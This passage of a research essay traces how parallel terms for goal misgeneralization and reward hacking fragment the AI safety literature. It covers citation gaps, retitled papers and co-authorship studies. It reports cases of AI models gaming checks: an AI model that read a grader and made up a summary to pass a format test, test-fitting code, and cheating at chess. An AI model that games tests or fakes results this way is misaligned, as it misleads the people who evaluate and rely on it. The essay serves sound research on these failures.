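In Keys and Chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Collecting keys is therefore a useful proxy, but only until the agent has enough keys for every chest. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the test reversed that ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worth nothing and fetching them took time.

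Shah and colleagues built a similar example for *Goal Misgeneralization*, a game in which apples give reward and shields protect against monsters. An agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters are almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games did not, because they had seen the game without monsters.

These overlaps are not examples of the second cost, repeated experiments. Shah's group cited the earlier work, described its own CoinRun experiment as a replication, and designed its other examples to cover situations the first paper had not. A count of similar experiments would still have included them, so such counts are unreliable unless someone has checked what the later researchers knew.

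### Causal confusion: an uncited neighbour

Langosco and colleagues wrote that no previous academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization. The best-known paper on causal confusion is a good place to look for missed prior work, because it concerns systems that rely on the wrong one of two cues and was three years old when their conference paper came out.

de Haan and colleagues compared imitating networks that could see the expert's previous action with otherwise identical ones that could not. The tasks were getting a car up a hill, controlling a simulated hopping robot and playing three Atari games, where the extra information was a small number in the corner of the screen. The previous action is a good predictor of the next one because experts tend to continue what they are doing.

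The networks with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well or never caught up. The usual checks did not reveal this. In the game Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves on held-out data more accurately than the network without it, but played worse.

The paper also cites another group's driving results, which compare a system given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The system given the path predicted the held-out driving data better, but it averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4 and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision figures varied widely between runs.

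As in CoinRun, two cues agree throughout training, the system comes to depend on the wrong one, and tests on familiar data do not reveal the problem. But De Haan's systems learn from demonstrations rather than a reward, and their own actions cause the change of situation by taking them to places the expert did not visit. The paper measures how badly the systems then perform. It does not address whether they are competently pursuing some other goal, and a car that brakes only when its brake light is already on, for example, is not obviously pursuing one.

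So the 2019 paper does not contradict the claim of priority. It is less clear whether knowing about it would have helped. Its remedy of trying policies that depend on different cues would not work in the original CoinRun training levels, because a policy that seeks the coin and one that moves right both reach the coin and earn the same reward. The more general lesson, that researchers have to break the link between the cues deliberately, does apply. Langosco's group did this when they moved the coin in 2 per cent of levels.

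Langosco and colleagues had reached that lesson through work on robustness, where researchers also think about causes but do not use the phrase "causal confusion". An earlier text of theirs, which still uses the term "objective robustness", discusses research on learning features that remain reliable across many environments and suggests that this could help a model learn the true causes of its reward.

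The earlier text has 37 references, which do not include de Haan's paper or the 2020 papers on shortcut learning and underspecification. The January 2023 version cites both 2020 papers but still not de Haan's. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, cites the underspecification paper but neither of the other two.

A revision that adds older papers is some evidence that the authors had missed them the first time. But Krueger joined after the original preprint and did much of the writing for the later version, so the additions may reflect a new co-author's reading. The authors do not say that they had overlooked anything. For causal confusion there is no such revision, only a missing citation, and the papers differ enough that the authors could have known of de Haan's work and left it out. The missing citation is not enough to conclude that they were unaware of it.

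Other researchers soon started to close the gap. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots trained on reward functions learned from pairwise comparisons of behaviour. The learned rewards predicted unseen comparisons with 92.8 to 97.6 per cent accuracy, depending on the task, but the robots trained on them did badly. On the task of scratching an itch on a person's arm, the robot succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward.

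For instance, in nearly all the examples used to train a feeding robot, the spoon approached from in front of the patient's face. The learned reward was therefore higher the further the spoon moved in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head.

Tien and colleagues discuss causal confusion and goal misgeneralization side by side, citing de Haan's, Langosco's and Shah's papers. They explain that the problem they study and goal misgeneralization both involve misidentifying the features that cause the reward. Research on goal misgeneralization, however, assumes the true reward is present throughout training, whereas their robots have to learn it. Readers of either literature can use this passage to find the other.

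In 2024, Chen and colleagues made the connection more explicit by describing goal misgeneralization as one possible effect of causal confusion. In their account, earlier work had treated causal confusion as a reason systems fail to learn any goal-directed behaviour, but it can also make them pursue the wrong goal, as in CoinRun. This account is more useful than treating the two terms as synonyms, because readers can see which findings from one literature might explain results in the other.

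One of the paper's tests is close to the cheese maze. The agent has to cross a row of lava to reach a goal that is in the same place in 90 per cent of training cases but can be elsewhere in the test. Agents using the standard method averaged 3.5, and those using the paper's new way of choosing comparisons averaged 7.2. The paper describes its statistical evidence across all six tasks as not particularly strong.

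Their reference list includes another retitled paper, the study by Tien and colleagues, under its earlier title, *A study of causal confusion in preference-based reward learning*, which did not include "reward misidentification". A reader tracing the connection between the two literatures therefore has to account for changed titles in both.

Another example reached the goal misgeneralization literature through personal contact. A separate DeepMind team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often with an expert partner to follow. When the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points at every step, even though it could observe its own losses. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. The team had already suggested training with a wider range of partners as a remedy. Shah's group included the case in *Goal Misgeneralization*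 and thanked Edward Hughes, who had worked on the agent, for alerting them to it.

That acknowledgement is the best evidence in this history for the fourth cost, harder search. The behaviour and a proposed fix were on record within the same company, but the group studying that kind of failure learned of the behaviour from a colleague. This is only one case, though, and a literature search might have found the record later. The case also has more to do with the lack of a shared name than with too many names.

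### A follow-up under the shared name

Later work generally uses the new term. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites Langosco's and Shah's papers together for a single definition. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) starts from Langosco's definition. The abstract of the 2025 paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses "goal misgeneralization" throughout and none of the older names. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also uses the term. Someone who learns the subject from these works may never think to search for "objective robustness".

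The benefit of a shared name is easiest to see in a study that revisited the experiment with the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, began with the original code and settings and noticed that the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The gem's yellow also differed slightly from the line's yellow.

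This makes the 89 per cent figure much weaker evidence of a preference for colour over shape, because an agent that cannot see the red line is not choosing between the two when it goes to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze, five squares by five, with pure colours and shapes that stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million games. Like the original, the first agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Most of the next 100 did too, though they differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Several had no preference but could still find their way through the maze well.

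When a green line replaced the red one, many of the agents chose the line. Colour explains this more simply than a preference for shape would. A computer image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line by looking only at the red values or only at the green ones, and nothing in training favours either method. Agents that relied on green chose the green line, and those that relied on red chose the yellow gem.

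If this explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In the study's mazes with plain black backgrounds, the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second, a fairly strong relationship but weaker than expected. Agents trained to find a red line on a black background had only one colour channel to use, yet they split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, and this result remains unexplained.

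Of a further 512 agents, all trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A team that trained a handful of agents would probably miss such a case. Langosco's group had reported consistent behaviour in their experiments, but only across the several seeds they tried.

The follow-up was worthwhile even though it overlaps heavily with the original. Ramanauskas and Şimşek deliberately repeated the experiment, found a flaw in it, confirmed the basic behaviour without the flaw and proposed a mechanism. They also connected their result to underspecification, because identical training had produced agents that performed equally well on familiar levels but differently on new ones.

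They could do this because they knew the original paper and had its code, and they probably didn't need a shared name for either. A shared name matters more to people who come to the subject later. Ramanauskas and Şimşek use only the new term, and the old one appears only in the address of the code they link to. A reader who searches for "goal misgeneralization" can find both the original claim and the correction, but one who searches for "objective robustness" may find the 2021 records, with their conclusion about colour and shape, and no sign that anyone has re-examined it.

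### Whether the older names marked real differences

The older names also implied different theories, so replacing them all with one term would lose information. "Optimization daemon", "inner optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" all imply that the trained system contains a process that searches for ways to achieve an objective. "Revealed objective", "objective robustness" and "goal misgeneralization" describe only how a system behaves. "Reward-result gap", taken literally, also covers agents that fail to maximize their reward because they are incompetent.

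The researchers knew this at the time. In their 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco observed that the alignment community had two main ways of defining objective robustness and inner alignment, and wrote a separate post to discuss them. Writing it took time that none of the four costs covers, although a dispute about theory might have taken as long even with fewer terms.

Whether a system contains an optimizer can affect the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a system that plans using one component to predict the effects of its actions and another to judge how good those effects would be. Better predictions would normally help the system work better in new situations. But if its judgements are systematically biased, better predictions could make things worse, because the system would pursue the wrong goal more effectively. This warning applies less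 clearly to a system that has no separate planner to improve.

The experiments in this history give little evidence about which kind of system they involve. An agent that heads for whatever shows up in its red channel can reach a yellow gem efficiently without searching for anything. The CoinRun agent is hard to fit to either view, because its actor favoured a direction and its critic favoured a place, and it is not obvious which to call its goal. On this evidence, Langosco's group had good reason to choose a name that refers to behaviour and leaves the mechanism open.

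The disagreement continues under the new name. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites Shah's paper, whose definition does not require a system to represent a goal, but discusses the subject under the heading "Misaligned Internally-Represented Goals". In 2020, readers could often tell from the term whether a writer was assuming an inner optimizer, but now they have to look for the writer's definition.

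## Case history: reward exploitation

Goal misgeneralization now has one main name, but reward exploitation does not. Researchers use about ten terms for it or for parts of it, and old terms keep reappearing. *GRACE-DS* (2026), a test of AI agents on data-science tasks, uses "reward-gaming", a term already in use by 2017.

### The names and where they came from

The oldest name, Goodhart's law, comes from economics. Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, and people usually state the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It also covers cases that don't involve computers, such as universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective.

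Machine-learning researchers usually cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) for the term "reward hacking". In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind chose "reward gaming" instead. They built small test worlds with two scores, a reward that the agent sees and a hidden "performance function" that measures what the designers really want. They called any mismatch between the two a specification problem and studied four kinds: reward gaming, side effects, interference with an off-switch, and misbehaviour when no supervisor is present. The two standard learning algorithms they tested became quite good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score. The group expected this because neither algorithm had any way of dealing with the mismatch.

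In a 2020 post, nine DeepMind researchers used the term "specification gaming" instead. Four of them had worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds*, so they knew the older name.

Other names cover only part of the problem. "Reward misspecification" refers to the fault in the reward, not to the agent's behaviour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) make this distinction in *The Effects Of Reward Misspecification*, where the title names the fault and the abstract uses "reward hacking" for the behaviour. "Reward tampering" covers only interference with the source of the reward, such as altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. Tom Everitt and colleagues studied a closely related problem as "reward corruption" in 2017, then wrote about tampering in 2021. "Wireheading" covers many of the same cases.

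"Overoptimization" comes from research on language models. Developers often train these models against a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used the word in 2022 for what happens when a model is trained too hard to score well on the reward model. "Proxy gaming" appears in the title of a 2025 paper on detection, and "task gaming" in a forum post on the confusion over the term "reward hacking".

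### One paper under two titles

Like the coin paper, Skalse and colleagues' paper on when a proxy reward is safe to optimize changed its name in 2022, but not all the conference records were updated. In the workshop version, they wrote about "reward gaming" and called a safe proxy "ungameable". They switched to "reward hacking" and "unhackable" for the version published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

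| Record of the paper | Title | Term in the abstract or text |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper | Reward Gaming | Reward gaming |
| ICML conference website | Reward Gaming | Reward gaming |
| NeurIPS poster page | Reward Gaming | Reward hacking, with both terms as keywords |
| NeurIPS proceedings page | Reward Gaming | Reward hacking |
| PDF from the NeurIPS proceedings | Reward Hacking | Reward hacking, but "gameable" inside one figure |
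| Library catalogue entry | Reward Hacking | Reward hacking |
| Copy in an online text collection | "Reward gaming" in the file name, Reward Hacking in the document | Reward hacking |

Someone who searches NeurIPS titles for "reward hacking" will miss this paper, but a search that includes abstracts will find it. The preprint is harder to find for a reader who knows only the term "reward gaming", because neither its title nor its abstract contains it. That reader would need to search the full text or come across one of the conference pages.

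The effect on reference matching should be smaller than for the coin paper. All the versions have the same four authors in the same order and the same year, and the titles differ by one word, so a program that tolerates small differences in titles should join them. The text collection has a different problem, because its file name and the first line of the document don't match. Anyone counting papers by term would get a different answer depending on which they read.

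Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. The paper also goes by the title *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The two titles have almost no words in common, so approximate matching would probably fail to link them. A reader who saw both in reference lists could count them as two studies, though there is no record of anyone doing so.

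### Disagreements over which term is the general one

Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as two names for the same phenomenon, which they divide into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where a bug or gap in the learning environment lets the agent avoid the challenge. One team encountered both kinds in the strategy game StarCraft II. They rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. Some shields grow back, so the agents learned to let them recover and damage them again instead of finishing off the enemy. After the team closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. The first problem needed a different reward and the second a software repair, although Dharna and colleagues accept that the boundary between the two kinds is fuzzy.

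Shihab and colleagues use "specification gaming" both for reward hacking in general and for one of its six kinds. They put the exploitation of bugs in a separate kind, so the StarCraft agents that broke the simulator were gaming a specification in Dharna's sense but not in Shihab's narrower sense. Ji and colleagues, in a survey of alignment research, instead treat reward hacking as a kind of specification gaming.

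The term "reward tampering" causes similar trouble. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They report that Leike and others (2018) separated it from reward gaming, and they consider that separation imprecise because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering whose effects were visible in the state of the environment. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) avoided the term "reward hacking" because it includes tampering, which they did not want to discuss. But the 2017 definition of "reward gaming" covers agents that "introduce or exploit errors in the reward function", and introducing an error is very close to tampering. "Reward gaming" therefore excludes tampering only for readers who have the 2018 meaning in mind.

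The table below applies five of these usages to the same three cases.

| Source and term | A boat circles for points instead of racing | A system alters the memory that stores its reward | A deployed model invents an answer to pass a format check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues, "reward gaming" | Yes | Probably, as an error the agent introduces | Outside its scope |
| Skalse and colleagues, "reward hacking" | Yes | Yes | Outside its scope |
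| Pang and colleagues, "reward gaming" | Yes | No | Outside its scope |
| Shihab and colleagues, "specification gaming" as a category | Yes | No, this is reward tampering | Outside its scope |
| *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, "specification gaming" | Yes | Yes, if it raises the score and nobody intended it | Yes |

These differences matter most when someone compares rates. Shihab's group built a separate detector for each of its six categories. The specification gaming detector flags unusual changes in the ratio between proxy and true reward, while the bug detector flags implausible scores. A rate from the specification gaming detector cannot sensibly be compared with a rate from the 2026 study of reasoning models, even though both studies call what they measure "specification gaming".

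### Flawed training rewards and cheating on a prompt

Since 2025, the main dispute has been over models that cheat on tasks given to them in words. A model gets a reward for its score on such a task only if the task is part of its training. In June 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described this kind of cheating in a post titled "Recent frontier models are reward hacking". METR acknowledged in a footnote that the models had received no reward for their scores in its tests, but took the cheating as evidence that they had learned to cheat for reward in training and had carried the habit over.

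*Confusion around the term reward hacking* welcomed this clarification but replied that METR's results did not fully support METR's account of the cause. Models can also learn to cheat in training that rewards only correct outcomes, or from reading documents about reward hacking. A commenter on another forum post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a loose sense, so they may do things that training never explicitly rewarded, as long as these seem to count as solving it.

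A flawed reward can also teach habits that don't involve cheating on a task. A reward model that slightly overvalues the word "genuinely" will teach a language model to overuse it, and one that overvalues agreement will teach flattery.

The most direct evidence on the cause comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, the model has to complete several tasks stored in separate files, but the file that should contain an article to summarize is empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, found that it checks only whether each answer has the right format, and made up a summary of the missing article.

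The researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first with further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning. In every pair, the second model exploited the settings more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which is consistent with such training including many coding problems.

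So something in this training raises the rate of exploits, but it need not be a flawed reward. Training may have rewarded similar exploits, or it may have taught general ways of reasoning that lead to exploits in new settings. Nishimura-Gasparian's group could not tell how much each contributed, partly because they had no access to the companies' training environments. Some of the increase may also be because the models without reasoning training had more trouble making progress in the harder settings, which gave them fewer chances to cheat.

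Developers can sometimes explain why a model cheats because they know what they rewarded. Anthropic attributed Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code to fit particular tests at least partly to training that had rewarded it. An outside reader who sees only the cheating lacks this evidence, even if they call the behavior "reward hacking".

A 2025 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues explains specification gaming with examples of flawed training rewards, then demonstrates that language models cheat at chess. It does not analyze how the models were trained. The forum post points out that a reader could easily mistake the experiment for a finding about training objectives, but it does not claim that Bondarenko's group made that mistake.

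*GRACE-DS* uses "reward-gaming" in yet another way, for experiments in which some agents are prompted to maximize their reward. These instructions raised the reward only marginally, if at all, and lowered the quality of the agents' work on hidden tests. A reader who knows the term from 2017 would expect the pressure to maximize reward to come from training, not from the prompt.

The two kinds of research can still borrow hypotheses from each other. Pan and colleagues trained agents in four environments with deliberately misspecified rewards and varied the agents' size, training time, precision of action and quality of observation. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some cases their behaviour changed abruptly once they passed a threshold. A reasonable guess from this is that more capable language models will cheat more on tasks in a prompt.

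Nishimura-Gasparian's group ran a related test in which they let models reason at greater length. Every model cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of the six comparisons. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. Extra reasoning is only one part of capability, so these results do not refute the guess. They do show that researchers have to test such findings again before applying them to the other problem.

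Remedies carry over less well. Pang and colleagues describe collecting fresh human judgements on a model's latest output and correcting the reward during training, which someone who can only write prompts for a finished model cannot do. In the setting with the empty file, Nishimura-Gasparian's group told models to skip any task they could not solve. The rate of made-up answers fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7 per cent. The same idea worked less well in the coding settings, and it has no obvious equivalent for a boat-racing program that cannot read instructions.

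The forum post proposes keeping "reward hacking" for flawed training rewards and using "task gaming" for cheating on tasks in a prompt. This would make the cause clearer, but it adds another term. Nishimura-Gasparian's group already calls much the same behaviour "deployment-time specification gaming", and others call it cheating. Several writers, including the forum post's author, METR and Nishimura-Gasparian's group, have each had to explain that "reward hacking" has two meanings. The time they spent doing so is a small but documented drawback of the shared name.

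### The search for missed and repeated work

Researchers in evolutionary computation and game-playing saw programs exploit their objectives long before language-model developers did. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described an evolved circuit that was supposed to produce its own oscillating signal but picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Joel Lehman and colleagues' collection includes a tic-tac-toe program whose moves made its opponents run out of memory and forfeit. If different names had cut language-model researchers off from this earlier work, we would expect their papers to contain experiments that repeat it without acknowledgement.

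The paper by Pang and colleagues is a good test because it moved the subject from one research community to another. They wrote that researchers in text generation had rarely discussed reward gaming in concrete terms. In their clearest experiment, a program completes partly filled Sudoku grids, and a reward model judges whether the result is valid. They trained the reward model on a million labelled grids, including 500 invalid grids labelled as valid. Those 500 were the only grids that ended in 7.

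The reward model correctly classified 99.3 per cent of new grids from the same source, but it also accepted all of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7. A mistake in 0.05 per cent of the labels ruined the result when the group trained a generator against this model. About 85 per cent of the generator's grids soon ended in 7, and fewer than 15 per cent were valid. A generator that only imitated the grids labelled as valid succeeded 74.7 per cent of the time.

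A similar effect occurred in Chinese-to-English translation. The learned reward gave an ellipsis a nearly perfect score, and during training the share of translations containing one rose above three quarters.

Pang's group cited the earlier work, including Amodei's 2016 paper, Lehman's collection, DeepMind's 2020 post and the papers by Pan, Skalse and Gao. They also used a result from the overoptimization literature. A common remedy is to penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. Gao's group had found that a larger penalty did not improve the trade-off between that distance and quality, and Pang's group took this as a reason to tune the penalty carefully. Their Sudoku experiment also went beyond the older anecdotes by tracing a failure to a known number of wrong labels.

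Some apparent repetitions are only similar on the surface. In 2025, Malmqvist tested language models for cheating at tic-tac-toe, the same game as in the anecdote from Lehman's collection. But the program in the anecdote was produced by a search for high scores, while the language models were given a task in a prompt. The later study therefore provides evidence about language models that the anecdote doesn't.

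The clearest case of repeated work is in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. For two of the paper's eight settings, Nishimura-Gasparian's group changed one of the tests in programming problems to expect a wrong answer, so a model could pass every test only by fitting its code to the faulty one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini had built similar environments for a benchmark they posted in October 2025. Nishimura-Gasparian's group says it developed its version "independently and concurrently".

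The set-ups were very similar and the second team did not know about the first, which meets two of the conditions for wasteful repetition. Different names do not explain the repetition, however, because neither team could have found work that the other had not yet published. The later paper also adds five settings unrelated to code, so even the duplicated part contributes to a wider comparison.

Another way to look for missed work is to compare papers' claims of novelty. In 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote that people had often observed reward hacking but had not yet studied it systematically. Shihab and colleagues complained in 2025 that most existing work was theoretical or anecdotal, and Nishimura-Gasparian's group wrote in 2026 that little systematic research had examined what drives specification gaming. All three could be right, because Pan's group was writing about agents in simulated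 environments, Shihab's about methods of detection and Nishimura-Gasparian's about language models. The similarity of their claims therefore doesn't prove that researchers overlooked earlier work.

Skalse and colleagues credited Pan's group with the first peer-reviewed work they knew of that focused specifically on reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues had already studied "reward corruption" in 2017, and Skalse's group describes Everitt's corrupted and uncorrupted rewards as exactly analogous to the proxy and true rewards. Whether Pan's group came first therefore depends partly on whether reward corruption counts as reward hacking. Skalse's group cites Everitt's paper and explains the connection, so readers can judge the claim for themselves.

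### Do shared citations hold the literature together?

Perhaps the different names do little harm, because researchers cite the same few works whichever name they use. Skalse and colleagues' paper on reward hacking cites DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, as do Pang's on reward gaming, Nishimura-Gasparian's on specification gaming, and Dharna and colleagues' new collection. A reader who starts from any of these can find the post in the references. Dharna's group also includes Lehman and Victoria Krakovna, first author on DeepMind's post.

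The papers share examples too. Pang's group uses the boat that circles for points to illustrate "reward gaming", Skalse's uses it for "reward hacking" and Shihab's for "specification gaming". A reader who recognizes the boat can tell that an unfamiliar term refers to a familiar problem. The shared examples are good evidence against a complete split, and they may explain why it is hard to find a paper on reward exploitation whose writers clearly did not know the problem had other names.

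The links are weaker in some newer work on language models. The roughly 30 references in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* include DeepMind's post and Gao's paper, but not Amodei's 2016 paper, Lehman's collection or the papers by Pan and Skalse. Co-author Nishimura-Gasparian had published research under the name "reward hacking" in 2024, so unfamiliarity with that term cannot explain the omissions. The most important omission is Pan's paper, because Pan studied which features of an agent lead to more exploitation, and a reader interested in what drives cheating would want to compare the two papers' findings.

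A paper can also cite a finding but report it incompletely. Pang's group says that non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards do not exist, but leaves out the exception for finite sets of policies.

Pang's group also mistakenly cites the coin paper by Langosco and colleagues as earlier work on reward gaming, although the reward in the coin game was correct. Their reference combines the paper's old title and old first author, Koch, with the 2022 conference proceedings. The newer title might have prevented the mistake, since it identifies the problem as one of generalization, but we can't know. Pang's argument does not depend on the citation, but a reader who followed it for another example of a flawed reward would not find one.

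## What large-scale counts of papers, authors and constructs show

In the two case histories, some citations were missing, and one pair of teams built similar test environments without knowing of each other. A handful of cases cannot show how common these problems are, but counts over thousands of papers could. Published counts so far mostly measure things related to the effect of parallel names, not the effect itself, such as who writes papers with whom or how old the works in a reference list are.

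### Co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics

The largest count in alignment itself comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a study of how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. Safety researchers mostly study whether people can control advanced systems, while ethics researchers mostly study fairness, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.

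A paper counts as pure safety if all its keywords come from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all come from the ethics list. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, have keywords from both. Authors are labelled the same way, based on all their papers. The author network contains the 4,564 people with at least two papers, with a link between any two who have written a paper together.

Roytburg and Miller measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two people from the same group. They put it at 83.1 per cent. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent are to another safety researcher. For ethics researchers, the figure is 68.2 per cent.

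A high percentage of links within groups may mean little by itself. If nine in ten researchers worked on safety, most links would join two safety researchers even if nobody cared about a co-author's field. Roytburg and Miller therefore kept the network fixed, shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random 1,000 times, and recalculated homophily each time. The real figure was higher than chance would plausibly produce (p was well below 0.01). The published percentages imply about 2.8 safety–safety links and 2.1 ethics–ethics links for every link between the groups. About 83 per cent of links were therefore within a group, compared with about 51 per cent if the same people had paired up at random.

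The meaning of the 83.1 per cent is less clear, because more than half of the people in the network (2,328) have used keywords from both lists. The three percentages fit together exactly if every link is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, with no separate group for mixed authors. Leaving the mixed authors out would not produce these figures, because homophily among the remaining authors would be 100 per cent. A pure safety author has no paper with an ethics keyword and a pure ethics author has none with a safety keyword, so a paper they wrote together would contain neither kind and would not be in the collection.

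Under their stated definitions, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned authors who have worked on both safety and ethics to one side or the other, but they do not give the rule they used. They say the result shows that more than four in five collaborations are between people who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but the figure cannot show that if many of those people have worked on both.

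The labels also inflate homophily, and the shuffled-label test does not correct for this. Two people who wrote only the same two papers always get the same label, whatever the papers are about. Shuffling labels among authors removes that guarantee, which makes the random baseline too low. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels from them.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of steps.

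| Steps | Safety–safety pairs connected | Ethics–ethics pairs connected | Safety–ethics pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

With shuffled labels, 21.5 per cent of safety–ethics pairs would be within five steps of each other. The real figure is 16.9 per cent, which indicates some separation, though it is mild. At both five and seven steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the within-group average is no longer statistically significant.

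The abstract also says that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two communities. The corresponding result in the body is about authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people link most of this network however its members are grouped, so the concentration is very little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

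Even a perfect version of this study would not measure the effect of parallel names. It counts co-authorship, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people read and cite many researchers they have never written with. It also leaves out arXiv preprints and forum posts, where much of the vocabulary for goal misgeneralization first appeared.

The keywords create a further difficulty, because vocabulary helps to define the groups. The safety list includes "reward hacking", "specification gaming", "objective misspecification" and "Goodhart's law". The 83.1 per cent would be the same even if researchers who used the first term had never worked with researchers who used the second, since both terms count as safety. "Interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, although Roytburg and Miller point out that both deal with the opacity of models. Two papers on much the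 same subject can therefore fall into different groups because of their wording.

Safety and ethics also differ in their aims, and a shared glossary would not settle two of the arguments between them. Some critics of AI safety argue that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI systems are harming now. Some engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model.

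### A ratio that would isolate names

A better measurement would start with papers about a single phenomenon, chosen by people who had read them and not by keyword. It would sort these papers by the name they use and count the citations among them. The cross-citation ratio is

citations observed between papers with different names ÷ citations expected between them under random mixing.

Random mixing means authors choose which earlier papers on the phenomenon to cite without regard to the name those papers use. A ratio of 1 would mean that names make no difference to citation, and a ratio of 0 would mean that nobody cites papers that use a different name.

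In an invented example, a phenomenon has an older and a newer name, and the papers about it contain 200 citations to one another. Papers using the newer name make 150 of these, and papers using the older name make 50. Of the earlier papers available to cite, 70 per cent use the older name and 30 per cent use the newer one. Under random mixing, 105 of the 150 citations (70 per cent) and 15 of the 50 (30 per cent) would cross from one name to the other, a total of 120. If only 36 cross, the ratio of actual to expected crossings is 36 ÷ 120 = 0.3.

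Differences in community, subject or date could also produce a ratio of 0.3, so the ratio alone is not strong evidence that names divide the literature. Date matters because papers with the older name are usually older, and authors may prefer recent work.

Calculating the expected number from papers that match in all three respects would fix this. If that lowered it from 120 to 48, the ratio would become 36 ÷ 48 = 0.75, and most of the apparent effect of names would be due to who knew whom and when they wrote. Researchers doing the count would also have to treat each retitled paper, such as the two in the case histories, as one work and decide how to handle papers that use both names.

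Matching cannot fully separate the effect of different names from the effect of separate communities, since a group that keeps to itself is likely to develop its own terms. But if two groups cite each other more after adopting a common term, and similar groups that kept separate terms do not, the common term probably contributed.

### Two literatures on scoring text

One machine-learning study on a subject that matters to alignment comes fairly close to this measurement. Reward models score a language model's output to improve it through training, while evaluation metrics score it so that people can judge its quality. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that the two serve nearly the same purpose, but that researchers use different terms for the same methods and repeat each other's mistakes.

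He collected up to 300 papers a year on metrics and up to 300 on reward models from 2021 to 2025, which gave about 10,000 citations per subject per year. He counted a citation as going to the metrics literature if the cited paper had the word "metric" in its title or abstract, and to the reward literature if it had "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Fewer than 10 per cent of citations crossed between the fields. Almost 40 per cent of the citations in reward-model papers went to the reward literature, while 15 to 20 per cent of those in metrics papers went to the metrics literature.

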